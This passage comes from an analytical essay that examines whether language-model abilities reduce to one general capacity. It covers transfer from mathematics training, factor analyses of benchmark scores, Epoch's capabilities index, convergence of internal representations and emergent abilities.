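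Some evidence favours specialised systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to questions that came up in practice, and OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, ranked first on the qualities the study charted. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a paper claiming that general models outperform specialised clinical tools, and a reply that limited benchmarks constrain that conclusion. Both results could be right, because a benchmark may reward reasoning through a hard case, while a doctor between patients may want a short answer with a good reference. A clinical product can also be a general model with a medical library attached, which makes it hard to count its success as evidence for either side.

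Money probably explains part of the general models' success. A company can sell a general model to every kind of customer, so it can afford to spend more on computation than sales of a purely medical model would cover. General models could therefore win without having a general capacity, perhaps because they were trained on more medical text than the medical models were. To find out whether they have such a capacity, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

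### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They found that for most of the models that excelled at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. Gains carried over more in models tuned by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, than in models tuned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. But the models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment.

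The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only those with correct answers. They trained another copy on the problems alone, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| | Before | Imitating solutions | Rewards for right answers |
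|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The last row covers everyday tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the copy that learned by imitation lost more than half its score on these everyday tasks and got worse at programming. The copy that learned from rewards improved in every row.

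The gain in planning is the most striking but the least trustworthy. Huan and colleagues also trained a third copy of the model to imitate short solutions with no extended reasoning. Its mathematics average rose by less than five points, yet its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, so better mathematics can hardly have caused the gain in planning. I suspect that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in a usable form, and that any of the three kinds of training fixed this.

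The oddity distorts the paper's main measure, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The third copy, which learned the least mathematics, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, while the copy trained on rewards has 79.6. Excluding planning tasks, the average gain on other reasoning tasks is about 9.5 points for the copy trained on rewards and about 1 point for the copy that imitated long solutions.

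Training on mathematics alone raised programming scores by eleven points, which is evidence of transfer between kinds of task and is hard to explain if models learn each subject only from its own material. The gain was large in science and programming, which, like mathematics, require working through several steps, but under three points on medical questions, where knowledge matters more. Thomson's theory of human test scores predicts this pattern, since it holds that practice on one task helps with others to the extent that they draw on the same processes. If training instead raised a single capacity, the small gain in medicine would need further explanation.

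Imitation also changed the model more than training on rewards did. When asked for a resignation email with a title in a particular kind of bracket, the copy trained by imitation filled its response with "wait" and "hmm", as though it were solving an equation. The researchers counted 158 word choices that had shifted noticeably from the original model's, compared with 14 for the copy trained on rewards. Part of the reward-trained copy's advantage may therefore be that its training did less damage.

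This complicates the scaling claim, because training the same model on the same problems raised nearly all its scores under one method and sharply lowered half of them under another. The effect of "more training" therefore depends on the method. However, this is a single experiment on a fairly small model, and it has no control trained with rewards on another subject, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from mathematics and how much from practice at answering questions.

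### What a cat can do

All these tests take place on a screen. In February 2026 LeCun told an audience in Delhi that no robot can yet match a cat's basic physical understanding and control, according to the Hindustan Times article *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He thinks text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, because public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. The comparison is suggestive, but bytes are a crude measure because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. Children born blind also grow up able to reason.

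The gap matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. Plumbing and nursing presumably count as work under OpenAI's charter, but a system could satisfy Hassabis's definition without being able to cross a room. Someone who believes intelligence is a single capacity can attribute robots' clumsiness to their bodies or to a shortage of data about movement. That may be right, but it would still mean that ability in one domain doesn't transfer to another without the right equipment and experience.

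Robotics researchers are trying to build generalists. *π0.7* (April 2026) describes its model as a "steerable generalist robotic foundation model with emergent capabilities", and it follows earlier general controllers such as RT-1 (2022) and Octo (2024). The label doesn't settle LeCun's point about the cat or the preprint's prediction about laundry. To test the prediction, someone would have to give a generalist and a laundry specialist the same robot, computation and hours of practice, and compare how well they fold.

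## Whether language models' test scores reduce to one number

Researchers have tested language models on hundreds of benchmarks, so they can treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and analyse the scores much as Spearman analysed schoolboys' marks. Several groups have done this since 2023, and nearly all the correlations they report are positive. The groups disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores and what the largest one measures.

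### One factor, three or five

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They settled on three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) but lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

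The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, although a second statistical method gave much the same factors. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest versions of InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, when the average was 0 and only one other model reached 1. Those two account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores. The factors correlate with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so there could still be a general factor above them.

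Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Their twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests. A statistical model with only a general factor fitted the scores badly, and so did their original hypothesis of four narrower abilities beneath that factor. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in a model that also included a second factor for knowledge and reading, plus three links between pairs of similar tests.

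Nine of the twelve tests were parts of one benchmark, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. That probably made the general factor look stronger than it would in a more varied set of tests. None of the tests involved spatial ability, which is partly why Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. They left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training. Krakauer later cited them as favouring achievement, which is more definite than what they wrote.

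In their data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are largely stand-ins for size. Across 4,395 models, the average correlation between scores on 19 sets of puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns subtracted the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. The remaining correlation is substantial, but it might come from other aspects of scale, such as the amount of training text. Subtracting the effect of size may also remove some of the common capacity in dispute, because according to the scaling claim, bigger models have more of it.

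Kearns estimated the number of factors using parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with random tables of the same dimensions. The estimate was five, or six after the correction for size. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied the same method to 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The two results need not conflict. Chance patterns are weaker in random tables with thousands of rows, so a minor factor that would be missed among 156 models can be detected among Kearns's 4,395.

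Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks. They fitted each structure to some of the answers and used it to predict the others. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted best, with an average error of 0.21. Six unrelated factors, with no general ability, had an error of 0.22, and a single general factor had 0.23. The structure with six unrelated factors presumably did well because a model's other answers on a benchmark best predict its next answer there. It did worse at reproducing the correlations between benchmarks, which it assumes to be zero.

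| Study | Models | Tests | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor (65.6%) plus one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor plus one for each benchmark |

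The percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on how many tests there are, how similar the tests are and how widely the models differ. The large samples also contain fewer independent models than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models.

One of their other results favours the scaling claim. They estimated how consistently scores rise with size across different benchmarks, model designs and contributors, on a scale where 1 means the trend is the same everywhere. The figure was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. Size therefore predicts the shared part of performance much more dependably than it predicts performance on a particular benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also found that in some cases, progress from scaling on one benchmark went with worse performance on another.

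### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single score for each model. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that every model has one level of capability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. As Epoch AI explains, the expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which can be written as

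expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. If the steepness is 0.3, the same three models should score 5%, 50% and 95%, so the benchmark saturates after a fairly small improvement in capability. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test by using other models that have taken both models' tests.

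The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. The scale has no maximum, and no point on it is special. Putting a threshold for AGI at 160 or 200 would be as much a choice as setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A model's score can also shift slightly when new results are added, even if its own results haven't changed.

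This procedure would give each model a single number even if its abilities were unrelated, so the evidence lies in how well that number predicts the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used 39 benchmarks, a single dimension fits the data very well. However, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model could score 160 on the mathematics index but 155 on the general one.

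Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest that scores largely, but not entirely, reduce to one number. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If the subjects were unrelated, the second figure would be close to zero. If a single ability explained everything apart from measurement error, and the tests were equally reliable, the two figures would be about the same. Both are probably higher than they would be among models of the same age, because a model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

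### The component that turned out to be Claude

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variance. That is much less than the 90% Krakauer reports for five benchmarks, probably because Epoch's set is more varied. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. This tends to smooth out the unusual score patterns that would make up a second dimension.

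A second component appeared anyway, though it was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for computer-use and office tasks, and negative weights for understanding videos and for some very hard mathematics problems. A colleague who saw this recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

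The likely cause is that Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that take many steps, and this did not also produce exceptional mathematics. If one ability governed everything, a company could make its model better or worse overall but could hardly give it its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI treats this as only "a bit of evidence" that abilities are separate, which seems right for a borderline result from 2025.

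### Krakauer's rise and fall

To look for changes over time, Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. Nineteen models have results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For these models, the first component explains 90% of the variance.

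Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone would make scores rise together. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variance and all ten correlations stayed positive, so the shared dimension is not just a result of comparing old models with new ones.

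His eigenvalues for the five benchmarks are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. From these one can calculate an effective number of dimensions,

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

which is 1 if one component has all the variance and 5 if all the components have equal shares. The eigenvalues add up to 5.03 and their squares to 20.39, so d = 25.30/20.39, or about 1.24. Five tests that cover arithmetic, code and graduate science behave almost like a single test.

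Krakauer puts the effective number of dimensions, d, at 1.23, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that it rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as models that reason at length arrived. He calculated that rise by adding models in order of release, so the final value should cover all 19 models and equal 1.23. When the first component holds about 90% of the variance, d cannot be above about 1.25. The 1.9 may be left over from an earlier version of the data.

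His case that capability is spreading into more dimensions also depends on a comparison between periods that uses four of the five benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to laboratories all enlarging the same kind of model at the time. He argues that they later began to specialise in different designs, long chains of reasoning and tool use.

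The last row can't support that explanation. If four models take four unrelated tests, the first component explains about 60% of the variance on average, because with so few models chance produces large correlations. A result of 64% is therefore close to what noise would give. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few for a significance test. He found no significant second component in any of the seven analyses he could test, including the two middle periods.

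The drop between the middle periods is slightly better supported. On five benchmarks, the share of the variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 77%. But the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% at the same time, and scores near the top of a test have less room to differ. If differences in common ability have a standard deviation of 15 points and each test adds its own variation of 5 points, any two tests correlate at 225/250 = 0.9, and the first component of five tests explains 92% of the variance. If the models then bunch together so that the 15 points become 7.5 while the test-specific variation stays at 5, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%, although the tests still measure the same single ability.

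A ceiling could also reduce the test-specific variation, in which case correlations would fall less. The earlier period was also longer, at about thirteen months compared with about six, so its group had more time to include both weak and strong models, which would raise its correlations. Krakauer's argument that the trend over time can't explain the drop rests on the mistaken claim that each period lasted only a few months.

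He also reports signs of trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from all 19 models' scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the component would produce most of this negative correlation even if there were no trade-offs. When K tests measure one common ability equally well, and each has its own unrelated variation, removing the common part leaves correlations that average −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

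Two pairs of tests were exceptions. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The same pairs had the strongest correlations after the adjustment for release date (0.86 and 0.90), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the weakest (0.47). The tests seem to form two loose groups, one of hard reasoning and the other of routine procedures.

When DeepSeek V3 joined the sample, the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, the largest change Krakauer found. He calls this "The Great Rotation", but it is small. Two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, so the old and new components give the tests nearly the same weights. Krakauer connects the turn to models handing routine work to tools, and argues that intelligence belongs to a person or model together with its tools. There are good reasons for this relational view, but these scores can't show it because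 the benchmarks were designed for models working without tools.

### Why the scores rise together

The shared dimension is therefore large, and the evidence that it is breaking up is weak. Its three main explanations have different consequences for the one-capacity claim.

The first is that a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world, where a developer can only raise that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. Early language models gave some support to this idea, because training them to predict ordinary web text produced systems that beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

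Shared training data could also explain the correlations, since the models in these studies all learned from overlapping collections of internet text. If it does, the reason must be that the web covers subjects in roughly fixed proportions, so a developer who trains on more of it, or cleans it better, gets more of every subject at once. Text that every model has learned equally well can't produce correlations, because they depend only on differences between models.

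Test scores may also correlate because laboratories work on everything at once. In what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and companies do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Suppose that ten skills are unrelated and that a company's score on each depends only on what it spends on that skill. Suppose also that large differences in companies' total budgets account for four-fifths of the variation in spending on any one skill, and that the other fifth varies independently from skill to skill. Scores on any two skills will then correlate at 0.8, and the first component of the ten scores will explain (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82% of their variation. That is more than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found with ten benchmarks, even though the example assumes no general ability.

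Neither Krakauer's adjustment for release date nor Kearns's for size rules this out, because companies with models of the same age and size still differ in money, staff and data. Claudiness fits the contingent world fairly well, and so does companies' heavy investment in specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. Companies might not make that investment if models improved generally without it, although Epoch AI notes that such training could itself generalise well.

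But it is also hard to accept that the correlations between scores are purely contingent, because training on mathematics alone raised programming scores in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. The most plausible account lies between the extremes. Some pairs of tasks share more ingredients than others, as in Thomson's theory, and developers with large budgets buy most of the ingredients together. This would produce a dominant first component, higher correlations between similar subjects, and the two loose groups in Krakauer's data.

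The difference matters for forecasts because, if one ability governs performance on all tasks, progress on tasks that companies can test cheaply should carry over to tasks that nobody has thought of testing. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." The index could rise just as fast in either world as long as companies could keep paying for those improvements.

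### Data that would separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores follow the general dimension on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its developers do not publish its training data. Benchmarks also attract attention when leading models do badly on them, so the unusual tests that people hear about are not a fair sample.

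Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to such a test. They gave models Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. The general dimension seems to miss this kind of reasoning, but the study tested only ten models. Many of them read images badly, so the puzzles may have tested their ability to read images more than their reasoning.

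Experiments on training would be more informative than another set of scores. Researchers could remove one subject, such as chemistry, from the training text and train increasingly large models on the rest. If one ability explains the scores, the larger models should do better at chemistry problems that come with the necessary facts. They should hardly improve if either of the other two explanations is right. Researchers would have to remove the subject thoroughly, because chemistry also appears in cookbooks and detective novels.

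Researchers could tell the other two explanations apart by training many models on different amounts of web text, with no material added to improve particular skills. If the correlations stayed as high as they are among commercial models, the fixed proportions of the web would be enough to explain them. A sharp drop would make the companies' work on each skill the more likely cause.

Companies could also settle much of this from their own records, whereas outside researchers mostly have only the final scores. The companies know when they bought data for each subject and how much they spent, so they could check whether neglected subjects improved as fast as the ones they paid for.

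### People and models on the same tests

All the factor scores above compare models only with other models, just as the pigeons' g scores compare pigeons only with other pigeons. Comparing models with people requires people to take the same tests, and a single scale may not be enough to describe the result.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried this on a small scale with ten models from 2025 and three tests that psychologists use on people. The tests were the matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. In the search, the player should not reopen a box that can't contain a token. Eleven people took the search and card-sorting tests, and nine took the version of the matrices that used letters and symbols instead of pictures.

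On text, the best models equalled or beat the people in all three tests. The models often did much worse on images, but people did not. People solved only 43 to 44% of the symbolic matrices, whereas people in an earlier study by other researchers averaged 81% on the pictures. Whether these models appear to have reached the human level at abstract reasoning therefore depends on which version of the test is used.

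In the search for tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering the state of the game. They averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. Models had trouble using the information they were given. They always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information.

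Haznitrama and colleagues then ranked the versions of the tests by how hard each test-taker found them. Two people's rankings typically correlated at about 0.79. The rankings of GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) matched the human ones about as well. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative, so they tended to do relatively well where people struggled, and vice versa. These figures are rough because the study had so few people and models, and newer models may have closed the gap on images. A total score would not have revealed the difference, because a person and a model can get the same total while failing at opposite things.

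## Whether different models form the same internal representations

Test scores show which answers a model gets right but not how it gets them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) examined models' internal representations instead. They proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more data and tasks, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one has seen only text and another only pictures. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Phillip Isola, the senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

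This is the most literal version of the idea that AI systems are converging. Huh and his co-authors say their arguments roughly agree with the slogan "scale is all you need", but add that some methods use scale far more efficiently than others.

### Lists of numbers and their neighbours

A model's *representation* of an input is a long list of numbers giving the activity of each artificial neuron in one of the model's layers. Similar inputs get similar lists, so in a language model "dog" is closer to "furry" than to "molasses".

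Researchers compare two models by checking which inputs are neighbours in each, because numbers at the same position in the two models' lists have no connection with each other. They collect pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each input's neighbours, the k inputs most similar to it, in each model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of those k neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all the inputs.

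Suppose k is 5 and the input is a photograph of a beagle on a sofa. In the vision model, the five nearest pictures show a collie, a wolf, a cat, a cushion and an armchair. In the language model, the five nearest captions belong to the collie, the wolf, the cat, a rabbit and a hunting horn. Three inputs appear in both lists, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, so two models could have an overlap of 1 and still arrange the inputs differently.

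### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set k at 10. They compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with five kinds of vision model in several sizes. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

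The highest score was only 0.16, meaning the models shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on many of 19 image-classification tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. The researchers suggest three reasons why strong models might converge: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

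They support this with a proof about an idealised world made up of separate events. For two events a and b, the *pointwise mutual information* is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding them close together. If thunder and lightning each occur in 2% of time windows and both occur in 1%, they coincide 25 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. One kind of learner practises telling observations that occurred together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the similarities between its representations come to equal the PMI plus a constant. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, then the pictures coincide exactly as often as the descriptions do. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

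Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the real world doesn't provide this one-to-one match. Words can hardly convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. They also think systems built for one purpose might not converge, and they had not seen the same convergence in robotics. They add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available chips, which could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

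### Wider and deeper models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. The problem mostly affects global measures such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. If each representation is a long list of numbers and there are few inputs, even unrelated representations get a CKA score well above zero. Keeping only the highest score among all pairs of layers also favours deep models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768.

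To correct for both effects, Gröger and his co-authors shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the calculation many times. They set the zero point at τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.5, for example, a real score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA and had relied on nearest neighbours instead, so their main result holds, but it is narrower than its name suggests. Better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues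 call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ran a more damaging test in *Back into Plato's Cave*. One of them, Alexei Efros, had advised three of the original paper's four authors. The team pointed out that in a set of about a thousand pictures, two models may agree on a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a larger set, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with a caption for the same make of car in any pose.

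The overlap between one vision model's ten nearest neighbours and one language model's was 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs and 0.008 on 15 million. Some drop was expected, because the ten nearest of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of 15 million are a far smaller fraction. But pairs of models of the same type, two vision models or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% at every size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore represent broad categories similarly but differ in fine detail.

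Koepke and colleagues also tried captions of up to 500 words, in case short captions had left the detail out. Agreement improved but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of inputs by similarity, vision and language models reached 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models. When only pictures within the same category were compared, the figure rose to 77 to 85%. That is about the same as for the layout of the categories (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar vision models). The models' agreement on categories and their agreement on detail may therefore differ less than the paper suggests.

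Researchers also dispute whether alignment rises with ability. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and found that alignment with vision had levelled off among recent models. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, extending the old trend line predicted the new models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the short, noisy Wikipedia captions were responsible, so they tested 21 language models with careful, detailed captions written by people.

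| Test of the language model | Data used to measure alignment | Correlation of score with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| MMLU | Detailed captions | 0.66 |
| MMLU | Detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | Detailed captions | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Detailed captions | Not significant |

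The quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Alignment was also higher with good captions, at just above 0.3, but still below the roughly 0.5 for models of the same type. Herbst and colleagues also used the ten nearest of 1,024 pairs, however, so their result restores the trend only for broad structure.

The original finding holds up only in part. Separately trained vision and language models share far more neighbours than chance would produce, mostly at the level of broad categories. When captions are informative, language models with more factual knowledge tend to share more neighbours with vision models. The evidence does not show that models are approaching one complete representation of reality.

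### A shared world, shared data or shared design

A shared world is one possible explanation for this partial agreement, but shared training data is another. Models trained on the same data could become alike by learning its quirks, so agreement between text and image models is stronger evidence of a shared world than agreement between two language models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports a method that translates one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples. The result is striking, but text models often learn from many of the same web pages, which could partly explain it.

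*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of shared data. The researchers trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared a set proportion of examples, and pairs with more overlap generally had more similar representations. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned different labels, such as the shape for one and the digit for the other. Their representations were more alike when the labels had more in common. Similarity can therefore come from people's choices of training data and task.

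Vision and language models may have no training files in common, but people took and chose the photographs and wrote the text, so both kinds of data record what people find worth noticing. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined 58 models with a measure that can detect the direction of convergence, and found that the other kinds of model converge towards language. It proposes that models approach the structure that language imposes on experience, which would fit the view of large models as cultural technologies.

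The best evidence that models' representations reflect a shared world comes from models trained without text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction inside a language model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation carries these directions into an image classifier trained without text, where the direction for an object's name raises that object's score above almost all others. This holds even for words that were not used to fit the rotation. But the classifier learned to sort pictures into categories that people had named, so human concepts could still explain part of the match.

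*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that certain models trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, up to a rotation. Its main condition is that each training example pairs two observations of the same scene. The paper concludes that such pairs, "and not scale alone", produce convergence. If so, developers can cause convergence by choosing the right training pairs, and convergence would be poor evidence that scaling leads every system to the same endpoint.

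Shared design could also play a part, since nearly all the language models in these studies, and many of the vision models, are transformers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that untrained language models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. They didn't correct CKA for width, so both figures are probably inflated, but the result still shows that models can score high without having learned anything.

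### Alike without being general

Usama and Chang also gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, so width is unlikely to explain it, but the pattern was reversed in mathematics. Agreement was high in the earlier layers and fell to 0.274 in the later ones, where the models produce their answers, so two models can apparently represent a question similarly and then process it differently.

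Systems that can do nothing outside one science can also converge on similar representations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built to work with molecules, materials or proteins. The better a model was at predicting the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Given structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, so they were alike partly because they left out the same information.

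Convergence would support the one-capacity claim if a better shared representation raised performance on everything. The results of Herbst and colleagues suggest something more limited, since alignment with vision correlated with scores on factual questions but not with scores in arithmetic. Alignment doesn't provide a threshold either. Two copies of the same weak model already have an overlap of 1, the maximum, so even the highest score doesn't show how much a system can do.

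## Whether abilities appear suddenly

If artificial general intelligence has a threshold, unrelated abilities should appear together, in a jump that doesn't move when researchers change the scoring. In 2022, it looked as though language models might show such jumps, at least in single abilities.

### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and gives dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost none of a set of simple sums right, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored well above chance. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.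 OpenAI's researchers thought its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and three times as many parameters, later did better than chance.

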